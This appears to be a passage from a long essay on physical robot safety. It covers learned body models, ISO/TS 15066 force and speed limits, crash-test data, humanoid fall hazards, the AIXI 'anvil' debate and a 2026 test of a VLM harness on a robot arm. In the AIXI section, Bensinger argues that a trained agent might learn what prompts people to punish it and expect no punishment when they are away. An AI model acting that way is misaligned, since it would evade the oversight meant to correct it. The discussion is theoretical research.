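Defenders can reply that engineers should test the behaviour instead of the network. Engineers could run the trained policy, record a hundred emergency stops and use the longest to set the safety margin. This is reasonable for an arm with one job but harder for a general-purpose robot, because the variety of bodies and tasks that makes the policy attractive also multiplies the conditions to test.

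They can also point out that Kumar and colleagues' robot did worse when a network had to estimate physical values. But a robot could use the eight unreadable numbers for walking and a separate, measured payload to calculate how fast it may move near people. I see no obvious reason why the second estimate would interfere with the first.

Google DeepMind similarly advises developers, in its model card, to use low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force control, and to add safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. So the maker of one of the most general robot models doesn't suggest relying on that model alone to keep people safe.

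### Bodies outside the training range

A policy may also have to control a body unlike any in its training. Suppose a policy has trained on arms of 5 to 20 kg and has learned to estimate an arm's mass and adjust its speed. Someone then adds 5 kg to a 20 kg arm, as in the earlier case of the unreported payload. If the network has never produced an estimate above 20 kg, it may control the arm as if it weighed 20 kg and again let it move too fast to stop in time. The policy's commands might look normal beforehand.

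A policy can keep working on bodies outside its training range. The A1 carried twice the heaviest load it had trained with. But Kumar and colleagues discovered this by loading the robot and watching, and the same policy might have a much smaller margin with a load hung from one side. ANYmal's fastest policy used the motors' full torque and top speed, which left little spare capacity for a heavier body.

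How a policy fails matters as much as when it fails. Without adaptation, the overloaded A1 mostly stood still, which is fairly safe for a small four-legged robot. ANYmal's limbs shook violently under a policy trained with the wrong motor model, and the humanoid thrashed when its policy ran while it was hanging with its feet off the floor. All three robots were outside their training conditions, but the last two would have put a bystander in much more danger.

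Body changes that happen mid-movement are difficult to handle even within the training range. The A1's estimate uses half a second of motion, and a gripper moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 75 cm in that time. The estimate may begin to change sooner, however.

The strongest argument for this approach is that an adaptive policy can handle changes that would make a fixed model fail. The mobile robot with oily wheels left its calculated bounds and hit an obstacle. When Kumar and colleagues wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily sheet, it succeeded in 90% of runs. As it began to slip, some of the eight numbers it uses to represent its conditions changed, and it adjusted its gait. The change was sudden, but it fell within the wide range of friction the robot had trained on.

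Researchers can widen those limits, and a robot that adapts loses less performance when they do, because it doesn't have to treat every load as the heaviest. They still have to choose the heaviest load to include, much as an engineer does when setting a bound for a forgotten payload, but the engineer's bound gives a speed limit that someone can check.

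## The case for safety limits that do not trust the body model

Safety engineers assume that a robot's controller will sometimes be wrong about the robot's body or something else, so they use hardware and separate safety functions to limit the harm a wrong prediction can do. In the braking example, a safety engineer would want the collision at 0.87 m/s to be tolerable whatever caused it.

The simplest limits are physical. A light arm carries less energy at a given speed, small motors can't push very hard, and padding softens a blow. Elastic joints put a spring between each motor and the link it drives, so in a brief collision the person feels mainly the mass of the link, not the inertia of the motor.

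Other caps depend on monitoring. A safety-rated controller, separate from the software that plans the robot's movements, compares measured values such as speed with fixed limits. If the robot crosses a limit, the controller triggers a protective stop. In a Category 0 stop, it switches off the motors at once and the brakes engage. In a Category 1 stop, the motors stop the arm as quickly as possible.

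The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the main rules for factory robots in its standard ISO 10218. In 2016 it added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. One method in the specification is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches. Another is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps the force below set limits.

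Engineers can combine limits on distance and impact speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates that a robot should start slowing when a person comes within 0.73 m, so that it is moving at no more than 0.42 m/s if it hits their chest. The paper also has the robot stop completely near a person's head, which needs a distance of 0.60 m, because the specification doesn't allow a moving robot to hit the head.

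ISO revised the standard in 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain that engineers can now certify an application as collaborative, but not a robot alone. A light, rounded arm may be safe with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade. The contact limits moved into the new edition unchanged. The part of the standard that covers the robot alone describes it as "an incomplete machine". ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from its scope.

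### Crash tests with light and heavy robots

Robotics researchers had little evidence on how badly a robot could hurt someone until *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reported crash tests of a 14 kg arm designed for work near people. At the German Automobile Club's crash test centre, the arm hit a standard car-crash dummy at five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, with an effective mass of about 4 kg. Every injury measure for the head, neck and chest was in the lowest quarter of the safest band used for rating cars.

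A volunteer then let the arm hit his chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s and his head at up to 1.5 m/s. He was not injured, even though the researchers had programmed the arm to keep moving after a collision.

The researchers also tested industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg against a simplified dummy head. The two heaviest had effective masses of 67 and 1,870 kg, but at the same speed their scores on a standard measure of head injury hardly differed. Being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 m/s is much like running into a wall at 2 m/s. In the researchers' model, an effective mass of about 17 kg is enough to produce 90% of the greatest possible force on a head.

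When a heavy robot hits a person's head and the head is free to move, underestimating the robot's mass makes little difference. Speed matters much more, and a safety controller can measure it.

But the head-injury measure came from car crashes and mostly detects life-threatening injuries. Haddadin and colleagues concluded that it was the wrong measure for robots. In their simulations, which used cautious assumptions, a heavy robot could break most of the facial bones they considered at 0.5 to 1 m/s.

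Mass also matters a great deal if the person is pinned against something. For a pinned upper jaw, the researchers calculated a force of 1.2 kN from the 14 kg arm at 2 m/s and 23.6 kN from the 2,350 kg robot. They estimated the bone would break at about 0.66 kN. At 1 m/s, the light arm stayed just below this, at 0.6 kN. Clamping accounts for most of the robot injuries in a union report that Haddadin and colleagues cite.

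The tests also showed that a robot can do little once a hard impact has begun. The force on the dummy's head peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the torque in the arm's joints had started to rise. Even an ideally fast collision detector made no difference to the injury scores, because the motors couldn't remove the arm's energy in time. A soft covering reduced the impact, but softer joints didn't help in simulation, because the existing ones were already elastic enough to separate the motors from the links. Very elastic joints can even be more dangerous, since they can store energy and then swing a link faster than its motor could.

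Contact detection is more useful when an arm clamps someone slowly. An almost straight arm can press very hard as it straightens, like a car jack, even if its motors are small. In simulation, detecting contact and pulling back kept the force below the level that would break the jaw.

### The contact formula

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are based on pain rather than broken bones. According to Zanella and colleagues, many of the thresholds come from a study in which researchers slowly pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents the person's flesh.

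When the robot hits the person, it slows down and they start to move. The spring reaches its greatest compression when both are moving at the same speed. By then, the energy stored in the spring is

½ × reduced mass × speed²

where the speed is the robot's speed relative to the person just before impact, and

reduced mass = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

Both are effective masses. For a spring, the stored energy is also force² / (2 × stiffness). Setting the two equal gives the greatest force:

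force = speed × √(reduced mass × body stiffness)

The table reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. That limit is for sustained contact, as when a robot pins someone. For an impact of less than half a second, the limit is at least twice as high, so at least 280 N.

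In the braking example, the 20 kg arm and the 40 kg chest have a reduced mass of 13.3 kg. At 0.87 m/s, the force is

0.87 × √(13.3 × 25,000) ≈ 500 N

which is almost 80% above the limit. To stay within 280 N, the arm would have to be moving at no more than 0.49 m/s when it hit the person.

A force of 500 N would probably hurt but might not injure a healthy adult. If the arm that hit the volunteer's chest at 2.7 m/s had the same effective mass as in the dummy tests, the formula gives a force of about 800 N. But he was expecting the blow, and a test on one volunteer is little evidence of how a frail person would fare.

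### Where the body model comes back in

The speed limit still depends on the robot's mass. If an engineer calculates it from the 5 kg in the faulty body model, the limit is 0.84 m/s instead of 0.49 m/s. Even if a safety controller enforced the 0.84 m/s limit perfectly, the arm would still hit the person's chest with 485 N.

This could easily happen under the specification's own rule for estimating a robot's effective mass:

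effective mass = half the mass of the moving parts + payload

Suppose the moving parts of the arm weigh 10 kg and someone fits a 15 kg tool without entering its mass. The rule then gives 5 kg instead of 20 kg. The mass of the arm can also be hard to find. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) compared different readings of the specification, but for one robot, the TM5, the only figure available was its total mass, including parts that don't move.

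The rule is also crude, because it ignores the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. A more accurate formula is

effective mass = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of the impact, M is the mass matrix from the arm's equation of motion, and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the point that hits the person. Zanella and colleagues report that the simple rule is often too cautious but can be unsafe in some postures. But the better formula needs an accurate body model.

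In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two commercial robot arms down onto a measuring device and found that the collision force varied by more than 100% across the workspace. The force was generally higher near the robot's base and at lower heights. The specification's formulas significantly underestimated some forces and overestimated others.

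How much an error in a robot's estimate of its own mass matters depends on what the robot hits. At the same speed, a 20 kg arm hits a hand with only 4% more force than a 5 kg arm does, because the hand is so light that the arm's mass hardly matters. The difference is 24% for a head and 73% for a chest. If the person can't move back at all, the 20 kg arm hits with twice the force of the 5 kg arm.

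Engineers can avoid relying on an estimate of the robot's mass by assuming that the mass is infinite. For a chest that is free to move, the speed limit is then 0.28 m/s, which is slow but, according to the formula, safe for any payload. The same assumption gives no limit on stopping distance, because an infinitely heavy arm with finite brakes would never stop. I think this is the best argument for limiting contact speed instead of relying on the robot to stop in time.

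According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the final draft of the 2025 standard included a similar rule that treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, even an infinitely heavy robot would hit a chest with 250 N. But the specification gives the lower leg a stiffness of 60 N/mm and an effective mass of 75 kg, because a standing person can't easily move it away. By the same formula, a very heavy robot would hit the leg with 530 N, about twice the limit of 260 N, while a 20 kg arm would stay just below the limit, at 243 N. Whether the rule keeps contact within the limits therefore still depends partly on the robot's weight.

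Measuring speed can also require a body model. If a joint turns at 0.5 radians per second and the body model places the tip of the tool 50 cm from its axis, the safety controller calculates a tip speed of 0.25 m/s. If someone has fitted a tool 30 cm longer, the tip actually moves at 0.40 m/s.

Separation monitoring depends even more on the body model, because the robot must start braking early enough to stop before the person reaches it. In the braking example, the 5 kg arm would take 0.15 seconds to stop and the 20 kg arm 0.6 seconds. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.5 m/s, the safe distance is 34 cm for the lighter arm and 135 cm for the heavier one, not counting any delay.

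The tool's shape matters too, because the specification limits pressure as well as force. Zanella and colleagues point out that when pressure sets the limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area. Replacing a tool that touches the person over 2 cm² with one that touches over 1 cm² would halve the permitted speed, and someone has to notice the change and enter it.

Some methods reintroduce the body model to let the robot work faster. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, the controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed. But the controller relies on the arm's mass matrix, so an error in that matrix could invalidate the safety limit. The response may also come too late in a hard impact, because the Panda arm's joint torques can change by only about 10 Nm in the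 10 milliseconds that a blow to the head might last.

### Testing the force on the real machine

Defenders of force limits reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that engineers can measure the force instead of calculating it. COVR, a European project on robot safety, published step-by-step procedures for doing so. Its *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* covers impacts in which the person can move away, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) covers clamping. In both, the engineer checks the measured force and pressure against the limits for the relevant body part.

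*Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (2026) describes a device for such tests. A soft layer and a set of springs imitate the body, and a load cell behind them measures the force. Because the device is fixed in place, it can't recoil as a person would, so engineers must reduce the measured force to get the equivalent force on a person. According to the contact formula, the correction is

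√(body mass / (body mass + robot mass))

This brings the robot's mass back into the calculation, but here an underestimate is harmless. In the braking example, the arm would hit the fixed device with 612 N. Correcting that figure with the arm's true mass gives 500 N. An engineer who believed the arm weighed 5 kg would get 577 N and would still fail the arm. The measured force reflects the arm's real mass even if the engineer doesn't know it.

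A force test is therefore a strong check on the robot as it was when tested, but it doesn't account for a heavier tool fitted later. Svarny and colleagues' results also mean that testing one position isn't enough, since the robot could hit much harder elsewhere in its workspace.

Conformance checking has the same weakness. But untested payloads are easier to handle here, because the engineer can test with the heaviest tool the arm can carry or use a speed that is safe for any mass. Neither option works as well where the arm might pin someone against a wall, because the force then keeps rising with the robot's mass. Engineers would need to leave enough space around the arm or limit its speed and force more strictly.

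The human side of the formula is also uncertain. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested over 100 more people and used the results to calculate force and pressure limits for all 29 places on the body. ISO expected the values in its 2016 specification to change in later editions, but kept them in the 2025 standard. Data from healthy adults may be adequate for a factory but would be a poor guide to what a child or a frail older person could tolerate at home.

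### Legged robots and the problem of stopping

A protective stop works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because the brakes hold the arm in place when the safety controller cuts the power. A humanoid standing on two legs may fall over when it loses power, and could hurt someone who would have been safe if the robot had kept moving.

The Unitree H1, the humanoid that thrashed on its tether, weighs 47 kg. If its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, a fall could release about 415 J, compared with 7.5 J for the collision in the braking example. If the 1.8 m robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Only part of the 415 J would go into hitting a person, but Haddadin and colleagues cite tests on cadaver heads in which impacts of 50 to 100 J fractured the skull.

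In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, warns people to stay at least 3 m away from a full-size walking robot. He explains that today's humanoids keep their balance by making rapid corrections with powerful motors. If a correction fails, the legs may already be moving fast and can hit anything nearby as the robot falls.

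He adds that small humanoids give a misleading impression of safety. Doubling a robot's size in every direction makes it eight times as heavy, so it has eight times as much energy at the same speed. A fall involves sixteen times as much energy, because the extra weight also falls twice as far.

A reader asked Brooks whether the robot could cut power to its motors when it detected a fall. He replied that by then the limbs are moving and the robot is still heavy, "like an axe falling on you". A strict limit on leg speed might not help either, since the robot may need to move a leg quickly to catch itself.

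The robot could instead lower itself to the ground before switching off, but this requires working motors and a controller that can keep it balanced on the way down. If the emergency began because the body model had the wrong mass for the robot's load, the descent would depend on the same faulty model. A separate, simpler controller might help, but it would still need some information about the robot's weight and how that weight is distributed.

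Brooks doubts that regulators will certify walking humanoids to work among people until someone designs a much safer kind. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids, but the physics behind his warning doesn't depend on that. A commenter who seems to work on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, replied that factories can keep humanoids physically separated from workers, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for developing a version that could safely leave its enclosure.

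Existing standards don't cover this problem well. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, which covers robots such as those used in homes, doesn't apply to industrial settings. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

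The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It excludes household robots and those that an operator steers remotely, so it would leave out many of the settings where humanoids might fall on someone. The standard was a working draft in June 2025 (ISO, 2025), and by mid-2026 it had become a committee draft that national experts were reviewing. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate these robots into workplaces.

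Until then, distance is probably the most dependable protection. A 1.8 m robot that falls flat reaches about 1.8 m from its feet, so Brooks's 3 m also leaves room for a stumble. Unlike a stopping distance, this figure doesn't depend much on knowing the robot's mass. But a humanoid has to come closer than that to help an older person out of bed, which is one of the jobs its makers have in mind.

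## Would a general learner discover its own body? The argument over AIXI

A learner good enough at predicting the world might also work out what its own body is like. Nobody would then have to weigh the robot's arm, give the robot a special routine for studying itself, or decide which simulated bodies to train it on. Researchers have argued over whether this would happen using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so if even AIXI would miss something about its own body, faster computers won't solve the problem.

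### An agent outside its world

At each step, AIXI sends its environment an action, such as a motor command, and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another.

AIXI doesn't know which program the environment is running, so it considers all of them. It discards any program that contradicts what it has observed and weights the rest by their length:

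weight = 2^(−length in bits)

Shorter programs, which are simpler explanations, therefore get more weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this method in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, or 8/9 of the total. If pulling a lever earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, the expected reward is 0.89, so AIXI pulls the lever instead of taking a certain reward of 0.5. If no reward comes, AIXI discards the shorter program. The full calculation weighs every program this way and also adds up future rewards.

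No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce another output. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of each program. Even if programs were limited to 1,000 bits, it would have more than 10³⁰⁰ of them to consider.

These programs describe everything except AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

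### The anvil argument

Rob Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself and an imaginary defender of AIXI, drawing on objections by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot that has a camera and an arm. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Every explanation AIXI considers is a program that takes in AIXI's actions and gives back observations and rewards.
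2. From its observations, AIXI can learn that the robot contains a fragile computer and that anvils crush fragile things. It can predict what the camera will show as an anvil falls.
3. In all of these programs, the actions come from outside. AIXI's formula assumes that the same calculation will go on choosing them, whatever happens to the computer.
4. AIXI therefore can't consider the possibility that crushing the computer will end the calculation. It just predicts the next observation.
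5. It has no fear of destruction to hold it back, so it might drop an anvil on its own computer if that seemed likely to bring a reward.

Bensinger argues that more sensors wouldn't help. The defender suggests a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in the computer. Bensinger replies that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly and still calculate its future actions as though nothing could corrupt its memory.

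The defender then proposes adding programs that can stop, where stopping represents death. Bensinger answers that a program that stops is always longer than some program that produces the same observations and then continues. If the instruction to stop takes 20 extra bits, the program that stops gets about a millionth of the weight of the one that continues. Both make the same predictions while AIXI is running, so no observation can change their relative weights.

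This is probably the most disputable step. A commenter on the dialogue argued that the simpler program may be the one in which destruction affects what AIXI observes. If AIXI has spent years observing a physical world, its best explanation is presumably a simulation of physics in which its observations come from a particular camera. When an anvil crushes that camera, the simulation predicts no more pictures. A program in which the pictures continue would need an extra rule to supply them.

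Another commenter pointed out that some programs ignore AIXI's actions after a certain event. Such a program could predict blank observations and zero reward forever after an anvil falls. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, entering a permanent state of zero reward is equivalent to dying. So AIXI can represent something it would treat as death, and the dispute is about how much weight it would give to the programs that predict that outcome.

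The same paper finds that AIXI already has a possible estimate of its own chance of dying. Some programs run forever without producing another observation, so the probabilities of all the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If AIXI gives 0.60 to one observation and 0.37 to the only other, 0.03 is missing. The paper interprets this 0.03 as the estimate.

Even on this reading, AIXI's behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because death counts as a reward of 0. The paper proves that an agent that knows its true environment will avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but will seek it if 1 is subtracted from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt the interpretation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they say they know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance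 of death, and it may just be a defect in the predictor.

Each turn that AIXI survives also reduces the weight it gives to some programs that predict an end. If one program predicts a 1% chance of ending at every turn and another predicts none, the first will have lost more than 99% of its relative weight after 500 uneventful turns. The relative weight of a program that predicts an end only when an anvil falls stays the same over those turns.

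### Learning from a camera or a magnet

Hutter's reply is known mainly secondhand. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue who had discussed the problem with him reported that Hutter thinks the problem won't matter in practice, because the agent will form a self-model by using its camera to watch itself act. Just as a person writing on paper can see their own hand holding the pen, AIXI would see the arm move after each command and learn how its hardware responds, much as Lipson's robots do.

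The commenter made an exception for the hardware that produces and stores the actions. The anvil crushes that hardware, so the reply is weaker for the computer than for the rest of the body. But most of a body model concerns the rest of the body. If an anvil lands on the arm instead, the camera keeps working, and AIXI can observe that its commands no longer move anything.

Bensinger considers a similar case where the AI runs on distant servers and controls a robot remotely. He agrees that destroying the robot would leave the AI's software intact but limit what the AI can do. He still expects AIXI to be unusually bad at working out that it should protect the robot, but gives little reason for this. A broken arm is an ordinary event in the world AIXI models, and AIXI could learn about it from other broken machines.

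The defender in the dialogue also wants to teach AIXI about danger, first by giving it low rewards as it approaches something harmful. Bensinger objects that "some dangers give no experiential warning until it's too late." Trainers could keep a robot away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it went near one, but a mountain rescue robot has to work near the edge, where one wrong movement could destroy it.

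The defender next proposes making many small, safe changes to AIXI's hardware under controlled conditions. For example, someone could hold a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI observe that its right arm slows down. Its makers would release AIXI only after enough of these lessons had given it an accurate model of its hardware.

Bensinger replies that a lesson about damaged memory is useless if the damage erases the lesson. He also thinks such training would cover only the dangers the programmers had foreseen. The defender answers that AIXI is extremely good at generalising, so after learning about eight dangers it should predict the ninth. Bensinger responds that AIXI would be learning what makes people press the punishment button, so it might predict no punishment for a danger they hadn't noticed or when they were away.

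That is a good objection to punishments but a weaker one to magnets, because the magnet slows the arm whether or not anyone is watching. If slight interference with the computer slightly distorts AIXI's commands, it seems reasonable to predict that an anvil would end AIXI's control. AIXI could then avoid the anvil without a concept of its own death. But extrapolating from mild to severe damage can fail if damage has little effect below some threshold.

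Bensinger cites people as evidence that a better design is possible, since they don't drop anvils on their own heads. A parent replied in the comments that this kind of mistake would have maimed or killed their children long ago if nobody had watched them.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Ordinary AIXI takes its own past actions as given. If a magnet changed the computer's choice of action instead of slowing the arm, AIXI would record the action like any other and learn nothing about magnets from the choice. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses the same programs to predict both its actions and its observations. If one program assigns the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.3, the action triples the first program's weight relative to the second's.

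Joint AIXI is the most direct way to make AIXI part of its world, and Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. They prove that it can fail in an extremely simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would spot the rule within a few turns, but for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on it. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards falls towards zero as the series gets longer, whereas with ordinary AIXI that probability never falls below some fixed positive number.

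The result applies to the worst case. Joint AIXI's choices are too complex for any of the programs it considers to generate, so Wyeth and Hutter treat its actions as if an adversary had picked them to cause as much trouble as possible. No computer program could produce the sequence of actions that causes the trouble, and joint AIXI might never choose it either. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments when it picks its own actions.

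More encouragingly, they also prove that a predictor that scales up its probabilities so that they always add up to 1 eventually learns any environment without randomness, even if an adversary picks the actions. In the earlier example, this scaling changes 0.60 and 0.37 to about 0.62 and 0.38. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

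Neither result shows whether AIXI would destroy or protect its own hardware. The paper accepts that the original AIXI treats itself as separate from its world, which is the starting point of the anvil argument, but it has no theorem about self-destruction. The encouraging result assumes that the observations never end. The scaling also removes the missing probability that *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets as a chance of death. The result holds only "eventually", with no limit on how many mistakes the predictor makes first, which matters if one of them could crush the computer or hurt someone.

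### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei acts on his world from outside, like AIXI, while Emmy's world contains her. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete and detailed model of it. Her own decision is also a fact about the world, which makes it hard to define what it means for her to choose the best action.

AIXI is too complex to appear in any of the programs it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI isn't among those programs either, so proofs that assume the true world is among them don't apply in that case.

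Bensinger's preferred remedy is an agent with explicit hypotheses about which physical parts of the world carry out its own computations. He calls these bridge hypotheses and admits that the idea is informal. Others have produced mathematical versions of an agent inside its world:

- Nate Soares, who shares many of Bensinger's objections to AIXI, worked with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor on reflective AIXI. It relies on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which can answer questions about machines that use the same device. The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation.
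- Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares it to people, who make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.
- Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 by treating the agent as a collection of bits on the environment's own tape. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that this assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.
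- Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, departs further from AIXI. It is a formal theory of how an agent could learn about the world while counting itself as a physical part of it.

These theories mainly describe an agent's computations and choices. Self-AIXI's model of itself, for example, predicts the agent's next action but not the weight of its arm.

### From the anvil to the robot arm

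The anvil argument is about an ideal agent that nobody can build and that destroys itself. By contrast, a robot whose body model has the wrong mass for its arm usually survives a collision, so it can learn from the mistake, although the person it hit may be badly hurt. A general learner that could read the motor currents would also have a good chance of finding the arm's mass before any collision, from gentle stops alone.

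Gentle stops don't reveal the most force the motors can deliver, however. Suppose a learner knows that the arm in the braking example weighs 20 kg but has never slowed it at more than 2 m/s², which takes 40 N. The motors might deliver whatever force the software commands, or they might do so only up to 50 N. Both explanations fit the learner's records equally well. But if the limit takes 20 extra bits to describe, a learner with AIXI's preference for short programs gives the second explanation about a millionth of the weight of the first, as with the program that stops.

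In the braking example, the arm needs 75 N to stop short of the person. The learner predicts that the motors will supply this force, but they can't, and the arm hits the person. The failed stop provides the first observation that could have corrected the error.

A defender of general learners could reply that this one should have studied other motors, all of which have limits. That would help, but the learner still wouldn't know whether its own motor's limit is 50 N or 100 N. Someone has to supply the figure, or the robot has to attempt a hard stop while nobody is near.

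A robot can usually rehearse an emergency stop, whereas AIXI can't rehearse its own destruction. Bensinger distinguishes errors that occur because a learner lacks the right data from errors that occur because it can't represent the truth, however much data it gets. Rehearsal helps only with the first kind, so a model that represents just the arm's shape would be no better at predicting stopping distances after a thousand hard stops.

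Rehearsal also depends on someone knowing which movements to try, and the Gripen's developers had concentrated on landings.

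## Does understanding a task bring knowledge of the body? Tests from 2025 and 2026

AIXI is a thought experiment, but engineers already let general-purpose models direct real robots. From an image of a table, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can plan how to carry out a request and send the robot a series of movements. Its training data covered pens, bottles and probably a lot about robots, but it's unlikely to have included how far a pen sticks out of the gripper on the particular robot it is directing.

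### From the pen tip back to the hand

In the pen example from Lou and colleagues, the software has to work back from the chosen tip position to a command for the hand, using the offset between the two:

hand position = desired tip position − (hand orientation × offset)

Suppose the tip is 12 cm from the point that the commands control. When the hand points straight down, that point has to be 12 cm above the paper for the tip to touch it. The VLM then tilts the hand by 20° to give a camera a better view, but leaves the position command unchanged. The tip swings 4.1 cm sideways and rises 0.7 cm off the paper, so the robot draws in the air even if the VLM planned the figure 7 perfectly. To keep the tip where it was, the controlled point must also move 4.1 cm the other way and 0.7 cm down.

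The grip matters as much as the tilt. If the pen slides 1 cm further out, a command based on the old offset directs the tip to a point 1 cm below the table's surface. The same error with a fork near someone's mouth could injure them.

### A body model that can return "unknown"

Lou and colleagues built KnowBody, a harness: software that gives a VLM camera images and tools and passes its commands to a robot arm. The VLM is frozen, meaning its weights never change. The system stores everything it learns about the robot in a separate, partial body model, which the VLM can query before moving the arm.

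KnowBody starts from one recording of the arm picking up bread and putting it in a basket, a task not used in the tests. The software compares each movement of the hand with how stationary objects shifted in the wrist camera's view. The VLM can then query the software for the direction to move the hand to produce a particular shift in the image.

The recording supplies only part of the body model. The arm's joints and links come from the hardware description, and the positions of fingertips and tool tips come from separate measurements. KnowBody therefore doesn't learn the whole body from one movement, whereas Lipson's robots try to learn theirs from many.

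A second type of query gives the position of the part that does the work, such as the pen tip, relative to its target. A third checks whether the whole arm can follow a continuous path to the target, because an arm may be able to hold the final posture but have no such path from its current one.

If the body model has no evidence for an answer, it returns "unknown". For example, if the hand never moved towards or away from the table in the recording, the software has no data to give the VLM on how such a movement would change the image. Measurement error can also lead to an "unknown". For instance, a rule might apply only when a fingertip is less than 10 mm from an object. If the measured gap is 8 ± 3 mm, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 11 mm, so the software treats the condition as neither true nor false.

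After each movement, KnowBody separately checks whether the arm made the movement, whether the camera image changed as the body model predicted, and whether the action had the intended effect. If a marker leaves no ink, the tip may have missed the paper, the marker may have slipped in the grip or dried out, or the hand may be blocking the view. The VLM is supposed to look for evidence that distinguishes these explanations before anything changes the permanent body model. At important points, such as a grasp or a claim to have finished, a second VLM call reviews the evidence without seeing the first call's account of its own success. But both calls may use the same VLM, so they could make the same mistake.

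Correcting the body model can also change how the robot should interpret an old experience. Suppose the robot calculated that it had closed its gripper 10 mm short of an apple, and the apple didn't move. If a later measurement shows that the finger is 5 mm longer than the body model listed, the gap was only 5 mm. KnowBody keeps the original recording, recalculates the gap and withholds any rule based on the old figure until new trials confirm the revised version.

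### Twelve successes against four

Lou and colleagues tested KnowBody on a Franka arm with GPT-6 as the frozen VLM. They compared it with the same VLM in Codex, OpenAI's standard agent software, without KnowBody's body model. Each system had four attempts at each of four tasks, and KnowBody carried nothing over between trials. They also ran two vision-language-action models (VLAs) for 20 attempts per task. Both had trained on DROID, a collection of robot recordings, with no extra training for these tasks.

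| Task | KnowBody | Codex alone | π0.5-DROID | π0-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4/4 | 1/4 | 19/20 | 18/20 |
| Push an apple onto paper | 3/4 | 2/4 | 2/20 | 0/20 |
| Pick up a marker and write a digit | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2/4 | 0/4 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

KnowBody completed 75% of its trials and Codex alone completed 25%. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about once in 80 comparisons. The results for single tasks are much weaker evidence. Even the difference on the duck, four successes against one, would occur by chance in about one in seven comparisons.

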